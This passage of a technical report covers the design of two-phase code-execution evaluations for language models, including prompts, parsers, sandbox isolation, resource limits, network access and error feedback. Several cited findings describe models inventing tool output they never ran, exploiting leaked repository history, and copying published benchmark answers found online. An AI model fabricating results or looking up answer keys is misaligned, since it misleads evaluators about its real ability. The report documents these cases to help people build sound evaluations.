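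A two-phase prompt should therefore require a program, and the wording can be short. In *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, Wang and Sang (2026) wrote two prompts for a tool that tests code, one that allowed the model to call the tool and one that required it to call the tool first and not answer directly. Some models ignore such instructions more often than others, so the scaffold also needs to count replies that contain no program.

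The next choice is whether to allow prose before the program. Prose gives the model room to plan, but the model may write it in place of the code. According to *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), prompting two Llama models to reason before acting cut tool calling from 79.5% to 31.2% on the smaller and from 83.1% to 47.9% on the larger. Wang and Sang found that on 23 of 100 programming problems, Llama-3.1-8B tried to call the function it was supposed to write instead of the tool for testing that function. When they asked it to write out its reasoning first, the number rose to 59.

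These models are older and mostly small, and a current one may do well with a plan followed by code. Both versions are worth trying on a few dozen questions that are not in the test. A compromise is to forbid prose but allow comments inside the program, as the PAL prompts did. The plan then stays next to the code it describes, and the scaffold can pass both to phase two.

The scaffold also has to find the program in the reply. It can search the text for a fenced block or use function calling, where the model puts its code into a named field of a structured message. Function calling depends on two things: a template that shows the model how to write a call, and a parser that recognises the call in the reply. If the template and parser do not match, the scaffold misses the call without reporting an error.

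Wang and Sang found that the wrong template and parser can make a model appear unable to use tools. They tested Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on a function-calling benchmark, following the general setup instructions for its model family, and it scored 0.00 on a set of simple Python calls. With a matching template and parser, it scored 0.96. Across 200 first requests from two parts of the benchmark, replacing only the template or only the parser recovered no calls, while replacing both recovered 196. In the original setup, 166 of the 200 replies contained a recognisable call that the parser missed, and the server reported no errors.

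Sending a test request before the full run is an easy way to check that a program with the right contents reaches the sandbox. Wang and Sang repeat their check with a server setting that forces a tool call, to find out whether the interface can deliver one at all. They also found that a stricter tool definition, which limits what the model can generate, eliminated all the misdirected calls that Llama-3.1-8B still made under its official template. The share of problems the model solved rose from 44% to 61%. A description of the test should include such settings as well as the prompt.

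The prompt should also specify how to produce output. In a notebook, a last line of `len(kept)` displays 200, but in a script it displays nothing, and phase two begins with an empty output. The tool description in *ProgAgent* (2026), a study of training models to combine tools, therefore includes an instruction to use `print`. It also calls for summaries of large data, since the software cuts off very long output.

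Another solution is to require a function that returns the final answer. This makes the program easy to score by itself, but it leaves the model only one number to examine in phase two. If the program with the `range` error returned only 199, the output would contain little evidence of the error. Labelled intermediate values would show 232 numbers divisible by 6 or 10, which the model could compare with the 233 it gets by hand.

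The last choice in phase one is how to keep the model from answering before the sandbox runs its program. If the model keeps writing after the program, it may give an answer or even invent the program's output. *Large Language Model enabled Mathematical Modeling* (2025), which tested DeepSeek-R1 on operations research problems, found that the model's responses sometimes described a call to a tool it had never used and included a made-up result. The prompts in *TUMIX* (2025), a system that combines several tool-using agents, limit the model to one script per query and instruct it to stop once the script is complete. The scaffold can enforce this by ending generation when the code block closes.

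Stopping there does not help if the answer comes before the program. In that case, the evaluator can delete everything outside the code block or reject the reply and ask again. Deletion is usually better, because rejection gives the model a second try at its program that other models don't get. Either way, the evaluator should log the early answer and compare it with the final one to see whether the program's output changed it.

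### Phase two: using the output

In phase two, the model can see its program, the output or both. The second prompt in Program of Thoughts gave only the name and value of the result. A model given only the number 233 in the divisibility example would have to solve the problem again to discover the missing brackets. If it also sees the program, it can find the fault by reading one line. Showing both is the better default when the score should reflect what a user could achieve with the model. Showing only the output suits narrower questions, such as how well the model interprets results. If the prompt shows only the program, the model has to simulate execution, which is a control condition and not a version of the test.

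A reasoning model may also be able to draw on the long private reasoning it wrote before its visible reply. Whether it still has that reasoning in phase two can depend on how the scaffold labels the output. *DeepSeek-V3.2* discards earlier reasoning when a new user message arrives but keeps it when the new message is a tool result. If one evaluator returns the output as a user message and another returns it as a tool result, they are running different tests, even with identically worded prompts.

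The evaluator must also decide whether the model may overrule the output. Let *p* be the share of questions on which the output is right, *v* the share of right outputs that the model replaces with a wrong answer, and *u* the share of wrong outputs that it corrects. Then

accuracy = *p*(1 − *v*) + (1 − *p*)*u*.

A model that has to copy the output scores *p*, the share of outputs that are right. Letting it overrule the output raises the score only if (1 − *p*)*u* is greater than *pv*, where *u* is the share of wrong outputs it corrects and *v* is the share of right outputs it replaces with wrong answers. When 90% of outputs are right, *u* must be more than nine times *v*, so a model that replaces 3% of right outputs with wrong answers must correct more than 27% of wrong ones.

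Evidence on small open models suggests that the losses can be large. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, used a language model to examine more than 32,000 solutions to mathematics problems by models trained to use code. Between 40% and 60% of the wrong solutions contained a conflict between the model's reasoning and the tool's output, and in over half of these conflicts the model followed its own reasoning. One problem was to find the square of the shortest distance from the origin to the curve *y* = *x*²/2 − 9. The program correctly returned 17, but the model answered 18, the result of its own reasoning. Ignoring a correct tool output accounted for at least 15% of the errors in every combination of four models and four problem sets.

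Wrong outputs can do as much harm if the model accepts them too easily. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) gave two Claude models 31 mathematics problems and secretly replaced one tool result per attempt with a plausible wrong one. Accuracy fell from 100% to 72.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and to 81.5% for Claude Sonnet 5. It returned to 100% for both models when the scaffold held back the first answer and prompted the model to check its reasoning, tool use and answer. When the models could choose whether to call a checking tool, they called it in only 26 of 109 attempts, and their accuracy was between 79% and 85%.

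The phase-two prompt should therefore require a check, not just permit one. The recovery to 100% probably overstates how much this would help under a two-phase protocol. In 50 of the 55 attempts with a compulsory check, the model called a tool again after receiving the false result. In 11 of these, it repeated the same call, which now returned the true value. A two-phase model cannot make another call, and only five attempts recovered without one, on problems easy enough to solve without a tool. A model may also find it harder to notice a bug in its own program than a false result inserted by someone else. With the check, each model wrongly distrusted a correct result in only one of 31 attempts, and neither lost accuracy.

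The answer format needs less thought but can still change the score. Putting the answer on a fixed last line lets the scorer ignore the discussion above it. The prompt should also state the unit, the rounding and the type of answer wherever these are in doubt. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi required models to submit their answers through a separate tool. In eight of 496 attempts, all by Haiku, the model gave the correct answer in its text but never submitted it. They excluded these attempts, but a stricter scorer would have marked them wrong. The evaluator should decide how to score unsubmitted answers before the run and apply the same rule to the unaided condition.

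### Code before language, or language before code

The two-phase protocol puts the program first and the explanation afterwards. Han, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HYBRIDMIND*, compared this order with its reverse. They solved problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions, in four ways with GPT-4o:

- It reasoned in words only.
- It wrote only code, and the program's result was the answer.
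- It wrote code, then reasoned in words about the code and its output.
- It reasoned in words, then turned the reasoning into a program whose result was the answer.

When code came first, the second prompt asked the model to think step by step and warned that the code might be wrong. This is very close to the protocol in this report, where the model sees both the program and its output.

Using words alone gave the highest accuracy on MATH, and using code alone gave the lowest. The two methods that combined words and code, one in each order, fell in between. The four methods also failed on different questions. Counting a question as solved if any of them got it right gives a score at least 10.3 points above any single method's accuracy, so an evaluator who runs only one will miss some of what the model can do.

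The order of language and code affects which errors get corrected. When the model reasons in language first, the final answer comes from running its program, which can fix a calculation error in a sound plan. In one example, the model had to compare simple and compound interest on $20,000. Its written reasoning set the problem up correctly but made an arithmetic error and gave a difference of $1,977. The program it wrote next returned the correct $1,599. If the model writes code first, it gives the final answer in language, so it can correct a faulty program but may also reject a correct result.

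Both orders of the two phases did very badly on FOLIO, a set of logic problems for which the model wrote formulas in formal logic instead of Python. When language came first, the formulas often failed to run. When the formulas came first, they distracted the model from reasoning about the problem. The model scored 70.4% with language alone and 70.8% with formulas alone. A second phase does not always improve on a single method, even if it gives the model more information.

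These results do not isolate the effect of order, because the single-method prompts contained eight worked examples while the mixed methods had four in each stage. The examples may also have taught the model to agree with its program. In three of the second-stage examples, the program's output is correct and the explanation confirms it, so they show the model little about how to use the warning. An evaluator who wants a real check could include one example in which the program is right and one in which it is wrong, such as the program that prints 233 for the divisibility question.

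### How two other designs handle code

*DeepSeek-V3.2* includes prompts that its developer used to produce early training examples of reasoning with tools. They show how a developer words the same choices, though they aren't the prompts behind the model's benchmark scores. In one, the model has no tools and must reason inside marked tags before giving an answer. Another describes a Python notebook that keeps its variables between runs and times out after 120 seconds. A third prompt combines the two, letting the model run code during its private reasoning. The model must call Python early, prefer code to reasoning in language wherever possible, and keep its reasoning short. Once it has an answer, it must stop reasoning and present the solution without using any more tools.

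The instruction to call Python early is useful because a model that leaves code until the end can use it only to confirm an answer it has already reached. But the prompt doesn't enforce the instruction, so the model can still answer without running any code. The limit of 20 executions also leaves room for a lot of trial and error.

Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, enforced their rule in software. They tested models on finite element analysis, an engineering method that calculates how a structure behaves by dividing it into small pieces. The model had to submit a Python function, which they compared with a reference version on set inputs. Their scaffold, SimpleAgent, let the model either run code or submit. It rejected a submission unless the model had run code at least once and its latest run had ended with exit code 0, which means the program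 finished without an unhandled error. After a rejection, it showed the model which condition was missing.

DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded in 32.9% of attempts when it had to write its function in one go without running anything, and in 65.9% with SimpleAgent. The refusal rule cannot account for the whole gain, because the model could also test and revise its code for up to 200 rounds. The rule also did not ensure correct work. Nine of the 510 SimpleAgent runs reached a token or time limit. The other 501 all satisfied the rule, but 146 of them (29%) ended with a wrong function. For the divisibility question, a program that just prints 233 would also satisfy the rule.

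| Design | Code | Runs | Condition for answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, code first | Required | One | The model has reasoned about the program and its output |
| Han and colleagues, language first | Required | One | None, since the program's result is the answer |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2*, combined prompt | Encouraged | Up to 20 | None |
| Hamdi and colleagues, SimpleAgent | Required | Many | At least one run, and no error in the latest |

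A two-phase test can apply half of the SimpleAgent rule by rejecting any answer given before the program has run. It cannot also require the program to run without errors, because the model writes only one program and cannot fix it.

Hamdi and colleagues also studied why models in SimpleAgent and a second scaffold submitted wrong functions after checking them. In 28.5% of the 249 cases, the model's tests contained the same error as its code. A check in phase two has the same weakness. If the model interprets "divisible by 6 or 10" as excluding numbers divisible by both, it will write a program that leaves them out and then accept the result as correct.

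### When the model solves the question before writing code

The protocol controls only the order of the model's visible replies. A reasoning model can work out 166 + 100 − 33 − 33 = 200 before it replies, then write a program that counts the same numbers, and report 200. The log shows code, output and answer in the right order, even though running the program contributed nothing to the answer.

*Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* gives an example in which this led to a wrong answer. A Qwen3 model was counting arrangements that are the same under symmetry, using a formula that must give a whole number. Its written derivation gave 2420/32 = 75.625, so the derivation contained an error. The model then ran code once, at the end, using the same faulty assumptions. The program rounded the result down, which hid the error, and the model answered 75 instead of the correct 88. This use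 of code would still have satisfied a prompt that required it.

Some cases are visible in the programs. A program that consists of `print(200)` calculates nothing, and one that prints `233 - 33` leaves only a subtraction to Python. *AgentHabit* (2026), a study of how agents behave on everyday tasks, separates runs that produce results used in the answer from runs that only print prose, values already supplied or a placeholder. An evaluator can sort programs the same way, and can find the most likely cases by searching the source code for the final answer. A program that computes the answer in a loop is harder to judge, because the model may have known the answer before writing the program.

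If the private reasoning is available, the evaluator can check whether the final answer appears in it before the program. Many providers return only a summary or nothing, but they often report the number of reasoning tokens. If the model uses about as many tokens before its program as it does to answer the question without tools, it has probably solved the question first.

Running the same questions without code also helps. If the model gets a question right in all ten attempts without code, a correct answer with code doesn't show that it needed the code. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* labeled each task as needing a tool or not by forcing the model to answer once without tools. A simple classifier could then predict the label from the model's internal activity before the model had written a word. Given one task of each kind, the classifier ranked the one that needed a tool higher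 89% to 96% of the time. This method requires access to the model's internals, and it predicts whether the model can answer without a tool, not whether it has already worked out the answer.

The most direct test is for the evaluator to replace the true output with a plausible false one before phase two, using a separate sample of questions. In the divisibility example, the output could give 46 numbers divisible by 15 and 187 remaining, so that its lines are still consistent. If the model answers 187, its answer depends on the output. If it answers 200, it either had the answer already or worked it out again while checking.

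To tell these two explanations apart, the evaluator can run phase two twice, once with the earlier private reasoning and once in a new conversation with only the question, the program and the false output. If the model answers 200 with the earlier reasoning and 187 without it, it most likely carried the answer over from phase one. If it answers 200 both times, it can solve the question without the interpreter, and that question should count for little in an estimate of what execution adds.

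## Setting up the sandbox

The same program can print an answer in one sandbox and an error in another. In two-phase prompting, the model can't write a second program to recover from an error, so a bad sandbox setting can make it fail the question.

Epoch AI's scaffold for FrontierMath is a good example because its prompt lists nearly every setting. In *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the model gets a Python tool with eight named libraries and a limit of 30 seconds per program. The tool returns only printed text and error messages, and keeps no variables between calls. Epoch AI kept these settings, the million-token limit and the separate tool for submitting answers in its June 2026 version.

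Most wrong settings leave a recognisable trace in the logs:

| Setting | What a wrong choice looks like |
|---|---|
| Isolation | A program reads the answer key or files from another question |
| Libraries | Many programs stop with `ModuleNotFoundError` for the same package |
| Versions | `AttributeError` or `TypeError` on a function that exists in another version |
| Time limit | Many runs end exactly at the limit, and some of the programs finish when run again alone |
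| Memory limit | A program dies without a Python error message, often with exit code 137 |
| Variables | `NameError` for something an earlier program defined, or a program that works only after another one |
| Output limit | Many outputs have exactly the maximum length, and the last printed value is missing |
| Token limit | A program breaks off in the middle of a line, or a run ends without an answer |
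| Network off | Connection errors, or programs that hang until the time limit |
| Network on | Requests to pages that host the benchmark |

### Isolation

Isolation should protect the evaluator's computer and also keep the answers out of the program's reach. *Benchmarking LLM abilities on postdoc-level natural science problems* (Avanesyan, Boldyrev and colleagues, 2026) tests models on twelve research problems in physics, astrophysics and neuroscience. Its scaffold copies only the public files into the container, and the program cannot change the data there. The scorer runs outside the container, where the withheld results are kept, so a program that lists every file it can see will not find an answer key.

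Some leaks are harder to spot. In SWE-Bench-Pro, models repair faults in real software, and the public containers hold the code from before the repair. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, found that the containers' version history still contained later changes, including the correct repair. When they removed that history, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 57.5% to 50.6% and GPT-5.4's from 59.9% to 56.6%. For ten of the 13 closed models, the score moved by about a point or less. The leak helped only the models that tended to look through the history, so it distorted comparisons as well as individual scores.

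A sandbox for self-contained questions usually has no such history, but the same problem arises if an evaluator gives the program access to a benchmark's whole folder to supply one data file.

### Libraries and versions

The eight libraries in Epoch AI's sandbox suit its subject, mathematics. NumPy and SciPy cover general numerical work, SymPy does algebra and NetworkX handles graphs. The other four are for more specialised mathematics, such as finite fields, p-adic numbers and arithmetic with very large or very precise numbers. *AIDABench* (Yang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 603 tasks with spreadsheets and other documents, and its container has pandas for tables, Matplotlib for charts and openpyxl for Excel files. A model that tries to load pandas in Epoch AI's sandbox gets an error even if its plan is sound. The phase-one prompt should therefore list the available libraries,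 as Epoch AI's does.

The list should include version numbers. Epoch AI uses NumPy 2.1.3, and NumPy 2.0 removed `np.Inf`, an older way to write infinity. A model that learned from older code may write a program that crashes in 2.1.3 but would have run in versions before 2.0. Other changes alter the output without causing an error. Since version 2.0, a printed list of NumPy numbers can read `[np.float64(3.0)]` instead of `[3.0]`. This will not cause problems for a model in phase two, but it might for a scorer that reads the output directly.

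Some evaluators let the model install the packages it needs while it works. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) does this, starting from one general image of about 1.1 GB for all tasks. This saves a lot of upkeep, but it requires network access, and installation can use up a short time limit. Package versions also depend on the date of the run unless the program specifies them.

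That last problem affects benchmarks too. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re list changes in outside software among the ways a benchmark decays after release. They audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and found defects in 28 of them. After repairs, scores across 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, while the ranking stayed almost the same. The repairs also covered instructions and scoring, so the 12 points don't measure software drift alone.

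The best precaution is to run known solutions in the finished sandbox before testing any model. Avanesyan and colleagues run two reference solutions per problem and check that each gets its expected score. They ran an earlier pilot before they had fixed the containers' access to the graphics processor, which is one of two reasons they give for not comparing the pilot's scores with their later ones.

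### Time and memory

A model that writes only one program has no chance to learn that the program is slow. Mao, Cao and colleagues (2026) timed GPT-5.4 mini on 100 tasks in *I-PTC*, a study of models that call tools from code. When each program ran in a fresh environment, execution took 747 seconds in total, or 39% of the running time, because a few programs ran slow brute-force searches that the model had written before seeing any results. When the model could work in small steps in a notebook, execution took under two seconds. A few programs can therefore hit the time limit even when the average running time is low.

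Whether a program finishes within a time limit also depends on the machine. Epoch AI's prompt specifies typical 2025 hardware. A program that takes 25 seconds on such a machine takes 35 on one that needs 40% more time, which exceeds a 30-second limit. Running too many sandboxes at once on the same computer can also slow programs enough to exceed the limit. The right limit depends on the task too. DeepSeek's notebook allowed 120 seconds, while Avanesyan and colleagues allow a single program 40 minutes because their problems come with up to 12 GB of data.

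The best measurements of how much such limits matter come from tests of coding agents. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* (Segato, 2026) describes experiments in which Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings with the same model, scaffold and tasks. The strictest setting stopped a container as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources, and the loosest had no cap. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of attempts under the strictest setting to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources and 0.5% with no cap. The success rate was about 6 percentage points higher with no cap than under the strictest setting.

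Fewer crashes explain only part of this. As resources rose to three times the recommended level, errors fell by 3.7 points but the success rate did not clearly change, because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, errors fell by only another 1.6 points while success rose by nearly 4, because the extra memory allowed methods that had been impossible before. On one statistics task, for example, some models began by installing several large data-science packages and, under tighter limits, ran out of memory before starting on the problem.

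The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, another set of software repair problems. Increasing the memory fivefold raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems, with ten attempts at each.

Gupta and colleagues removed both the time and memory limits from Terminal-Bench 2.0 at once and ran each task five times. They report that scores rose by roughly 5 to 10 points, but the gains for their 13 closed models range more widely, from 0.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.0 to 11.9 for GPT-5.2, with an average of 5.6. Most of the gain came from a few tasks that kept timing out. Removing the limits also widened Claude Opus 4.6's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro from 1.8 points to 7.1, although each score has a margin of error of about 4 points.

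In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that a single-run score could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. An evaluator who runs each of two sandboxes once could not detect a 1.5-point effect, and might mistake random variation for one.

These figures do not carry over directly to question answering, because coding agents install software and run long test suites, while a program that answers a mathematics question is usually short. The general-purpose sandbox in *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* used about 200 MB of memory at its peak. Ordinary programs would rarely reach a limit of one or two gigabytes, but a single table of 20,000 by 20,000 decimal numbers takes 3.2 GB. Memory probably has a smaller effect on most questions than on coding tasks, but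 a two-phase model whose program hits the limit cannot try a method that uses less memory.

Segato recommends setting two memory values, a guaranteed amount and a higher limit at which the container stops. If both are the same, a brief spike in memory use can end a run that would have succeeded. The two values should be close enough that scores at either one differ by no more than noise. Terminal-Bench 4.0 followed this approach. Its maintainers first ran the tasks with far more resources than they needed, then chose settings that left the results unchanged. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, and any later change to the resources will count as a new version and require new runs.

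Calibrating the time limit takes far fewer model calls with two phases because the model finishes its program before the sandbox runs it. An evaluator can save the programs from a small trial and rerun them with a limit of ten minutes instead of 30 seconds. Only questions whose output changes need a new phase two. If the phase-one prompt mentions the limit, a few new programs are still worth collecting, since a model told it has ten minutes may choose a different method.

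### Faults outside the program

Some runs fail because the provider's server doesn't respond or a container doesn't start. Epoch AI's records give an idea of how much this can shift a question-answering score. When Gemini 3 Pro came out, Epoch AI retried failed requests at least ten times and marked a question wrong if none succeeded. This happened on three of the 48 Tier 4 problems. The model solved nine (19%) and would have scored 25% if it had also solved those three. On the larger set of 290 problems, ten failures could have lowered its score by at most 3.4 points. The true losses were probably much smaller, since the model failed most of the problems it attempted.

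Evaluators have handled such faults in different ways. *TraceBench* (2026), a test of finding causes in time-series data, restarts any run that an infrastructure fault has ended. Gupta and colleagues count every failure against the model, whatever the cause. Another option is to leave out questions, as OpenAI did when infrastructure trouble led it to run only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified for two of its models, according to Epoch AI. A model that scores 70% on 477 problems could score anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4% on all 500.

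In a two-phase test, it makes sense to rerun the same program after a clear infrastructure fault, but to count a crash in the model's own code as the model's failure. The evaluator needs to set this rule before seeing the scores, or they may be tempted to look for infrastructure faults only where a favoured model did badly.

### Variables, output and tokens

Both Epoch AI and AIDABench use a stateless sandbox, where every program starts from scratch. In AIDABench, a model may run code up to 20 times on a task, but it has to load its libraries and read the spreadsheet again each time. Yang and colleagues chose this design so that runs stay separate and other people can reproduce them.

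Keeping variables between calls can help in a loop. Mao and colleagues compared persistent and stateless execution on 240 everyday tasks, such as scheduling a meeting or finding the cheapest way to buy a list of groceries. They tested two models under four configurations each. Persistence raised the average pass rate in all eight comparisons, by 0.6 to 5.7 points, though several gains were within the variation between runs.

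A two-phase model runs only one program per question, so keeping variables between runs can't help it. It can do harm if they carry over to the next question. A program that never defines `limit` should crash, but it may instead use a value left over from an earlier question and print a plausible wrong number. Mao and colleagues reran each of GPT-5.4's code blocks in a fresh environment to see which ones depended on earlier work, and 61% failed because a variable, library or function was missing. The same check would catch leftover variables in a two-phase test, where no program should fail for this reason.

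The AIDABench protocol normally also gives the model a summary of the spreadsheet before it writes any code. In a two-phase test, a summary like this could make some questions workable even though the model hasn't seen the data files.

The sandbox also needs a limit on how much text it returns. If a program prints every candidate it tried and then the total, a sandbox that keeps only the first few thousand characters loses the answer. Gupta and colleagues remove the middle of long output, which preserves the end, where programs usually print their results. They also return whatever a program had printed before a timeout.

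Token limits can change a score as much as time limits can. Epoch AI counts both input and output tokens towards its limit of one million, and a model that reaches 660,000 must submit an answer in its next message. Epoch AI raised the limit tenfold in November 2025 because models were increasingly running out. It also gave the benchmark a new version number and reran a selection of recent models. A loop can use up its budget quickly if the scaffold counts the whole conversation again at every call, as Avanesyan and colleagues' does. A 50,000-token conversation then uses a million tokens in 20 calls.

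The two-phase protocol makes only two calls, so the limit on a single reply is more likely to cause trouble. If a reasoning model uses most of that limit for thinking, its program may break off halfway and produce a `SyntaxError`, which looks like poor coding ability in the logs. Most providers report why a reply ended, and the scaffold should save that reason.

For a strict two-phase test, Epoch AI's submission tool needs to ask for a plain value instead of a function. The function that the model currently submits must return an object of the required type, such as a whole number or a SymPy expression, but it can run for up to 30 seconds, so a model could put a new search inside it. That search would be a second execution after phase two, and the model would never see its result.

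### A provider's interpreter or the evaluator's own

Some providers offer a hosted interpreter, which runs the model's code on the provider's servers and returns the result to the model. This saves a good deal of work, but the evaluator loses most control over libraries and limits. Two phases are also difficult to enforce, because the model may run code several times within one request. The evaluator can detect this by checking the log for more than one execution per question.

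Mao and colleagues compared hosted interpreters with a sandbox of their own. Their everyday tasks require data from simulated services, such as a calendar or a shop. In their own sandbox, a program could contact these services directly and go through hundreds of records in a loop. Code in a hosted interpreter could not reach them. The model had to request the data through separate tool calls and copy the results into its program. The average pass rates in percent were:

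| Model | Tool calls, no code | Hosted interpreter | Own sandbox, fresh for each program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 18.6 | 17.6 | 71.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10.1 | 9.6 | 59.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9 | 51.7 | 82.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 10.8 | 39.4 | 71.3 |

The gap has more to do with access to the services than with who runs the computer. GPT-5.4 passed 76.2% of the tasks in a mode of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that lets programs call the services. This result comes from a single run in which the model could also reason at more length, so it is not strictly comparable with those in the table.

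A hosted interpreter may be enough for a self-contained question, which needs no outside services. Mao and colleagues didn't test that case, but their results show that the same model can pass 18% of the tasks in one test and 72% in another, even though evaluators could report both scores as "with a code interpreter".

### Network access

Whether to allow network access depends largely on whether the answers are online. In July 2026, Epoch AI began testing models on mathematical problems that nobody had solved. *About FrontierMath* lists a command line and web search for this test, in addition to Python. Models get four attempts at each problem, with a million tokens of output per attempt. A search cannot find a finished solution to an unsolved problem, and Epoch AI removes problems once someone solves them. Epoch AI also allowed web search in a special run of the older, solved problems because,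 according to *FrontierMath Tier 4: Battle Royale*, those problems are not public and looking up mathematical papers is permitted.

Public benchmarks are more exposed. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, tested three Perplexity search agents on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, and on two other public benchmarks, SimpleQA and GPQA. They logged every page the agents retrieved and used text matching to find copies of the benchmarks on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. The agents found copies for about 3.4% of questions in Humanity's Last Exam, 1.0% to 1.2% in SimpleQA and 1.9% to 4.2% in GPQA. In some logs, an agent explicitly chose the published answer over its own calculation.

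A higher score on these questions could simply mean that they were easier, so Han, Mankikar and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and reran them. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. Even a drop of 15 points on 3.4% of the questions changes the overall score by only half a point. But blocking one site does not remove copies elsewhere. When they restricted searches to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell, though some of that drop may come from excluding legitimate newer pages.

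The rate also depends on the search tool. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, but these were tests of search. A Python program with network access can download a whole public dataset in a few lines without searching for it. To catch this, an evaluator has to log the addresses programs contact as well as the pages a search tool returns.

For coding tests, the company Cursor blocks network access by default, except to a list of package registries. It also hides the code's version history. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the two measures together lowered the score by less than 1 point for Claude Opus 4.6 and by 9.1 points for Opus 4.8 Max. Cursor introduced both at once, so it is unknown how much of the drop came from restricting the network.

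A two-phase test rarely needs network access. If its questions depend on outside data, the evaluator can save a copy in the sandbox and give the file name in the phase-one prompt. Every model then works from the same data, and a website that changes or goes offline during the test can't affect the score.

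## Returning output, errors and further attempts

In phase two, some execution output helps the model far more than other output. A traceback, Python's report of a crash, shows the line where the code failed and the type of error. If the code runs but returns a wrong count, the model may not be able to tell from the output that anything is wrong.

### What each kind of output reveals

For the divisibility question, the sandbox could return any of the following:

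| Output | What the model can learn from it | What the model can still do in phase two |
|---|---|---|
| A result, such as 200 | The value the program computed | Check it against the question and answer |
| An error message | Where the program stopped, and often why | Work out by hand what a corrected program would print, or solve the question another way |
| A timeout notice | The method was too slow for the limit | Use anything printed before the limit, or look for a shorter method |
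| Nothing | The program has no `print`, or it found nothing to print | Read the program to see which |
| A plausible wrong number, such as 199 | Nothing about the mistake | Find the bug in the program, or check the number by another route |

Error messages are most useful to a model that can run code again. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) gave seven models up to four chances to revise programs that had failed their tests. The models repaired about 77% of name errors, such as an undefined variable, but only about 45% of programs that ran and gave a wrong result. *Feedback Over Form* (2026), a study of small models, explains that name errors are easier to repair because a traceback identifies the undefined variable and its line, whereas a failed test shows only that the program returned, for example, 3 instead of 5.

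Under a two-phase protocol, the model learns what went wrong but cannot run a corrected program. This hardly matters for the divisibility question, which the model can solve by hand. But if the program was meant to search a million candidates, knowing which line failed barely helps, because the model cannot do that search itself.

Empty output is ambiguous because a program that prints an equation's solutions prints nothing if there are none, and so does a program with no `print` statement. The scaffold can add a line such as "The program finished normally and printed nothing." It should also label timeouts and memory failures, which could otherwise reach the model as the same empty text. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) uses separate messages for compile errors, runtime errors, wrong output, and exceeding the time or memory limit. A question-answering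 test can use all of these except the wrong-output message, because the scaffold would have to consult the answer key to send it.

### A bug that raises no error

The silent bug in the `range(1, 1000)` version of the divisibility program makes it print 199 instead of 200. A rough estimate will not catch this, because six of every 30 consecutive integers meet the conditions, so the answer should be about a fifth of 1,000, and 199 looks right. To catch it, the model has to read the program and notice that the range stops at 999, or count the matches exactly. The integers from 1 to 990 form 33 blocks of 30, which contain 33 × 6 = 198 matches, and 996 and 1,000 bring the total to 200.

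The same bug doesn't always change the answer, so a correct answer doesn't show that the program was correct. If the question had asked about the integers from 1 to 1,001, a program with `range(1, 1001)` would have left out the last number and still printed the correct answer, 200, because 1,001 is divisible by neither 6 nor 10.

Models detect explicit errors much more reliably than wrong values. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested six models on 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel or managing files. In each faulty run, one tool call either returned an explicit error (a timeout, a missing tool or a renamed parameter) or succeeded but returned an altered value, such as a number that was off by 20% to 60%. The models treated the explicit errors as problems in 91.3% of runs and the altered values in 58.8%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs where the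 call had worked correctly, so some of the 58.8% may reflect a general tendency to report problems.

The rates for the three explicit errors were within a point of each other, even though each error requires a different response. Kraishan concludes that models react more to the error message than to the content of a tool's output. The measure uses only what a model wrote, so a model that detected a wrong value but didn't mention it is counted as having missed it.

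In Kraishan's test of two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, instructing the models to check every tool result made no difference. They detected 60.6% of the altered values without the instruction and 59.6% with it. In *Tools Fail* (2024), an early study of silent tool errors, warnings in the prompt did help models doubt a faulty tool. Kraishan suggests that the results differ because the models in the earlier study judged a single output on request, while the newer ones had to spot the problem in the middle of a longer plan. Phase two is closer to the earlier study, because the model has only one output to consider and only the answer left to write.

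### One execution or several

An evaluator who sees many crashes in a trial run may want to let the model fix its program. Suppose 60% of a model's programs are right, 15% crash and 25% run but print a wrong number. If the model gets one retry after a crash, with the same chances as before, the share of right outputs rises to 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.60 = 69%. Unlimited retries would raise it to at most 0.60/0.85, or about 71%, because programs that run but print a wrong number never trigger a retry.

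The result is very different if the scaffold also reports wrong answers. One retry then gives 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 84%, and a second gives 94%. The score rises because the model gets more guesses and the scaffold tells it when to stop, not because it has become better at writing programs.

Programming benchmarks often return the expected output along with the program's actual output. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026), which tests models on obscure programming languages, runs each program on all six of the problem's test cases and returns both outputs for each. In a question-answering benchmark, returning the expected output would give the model the answer, though it may be reasonable for a programmer who already has tests.

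To learn whether a model benefits from its error messages, an evaluator has to compare them with extra attempts that contain no feedback. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, did this with three small coding models on 378 programming tasks. After a failure, the model had up to eight more attempts. The percentages of tasks solved were:

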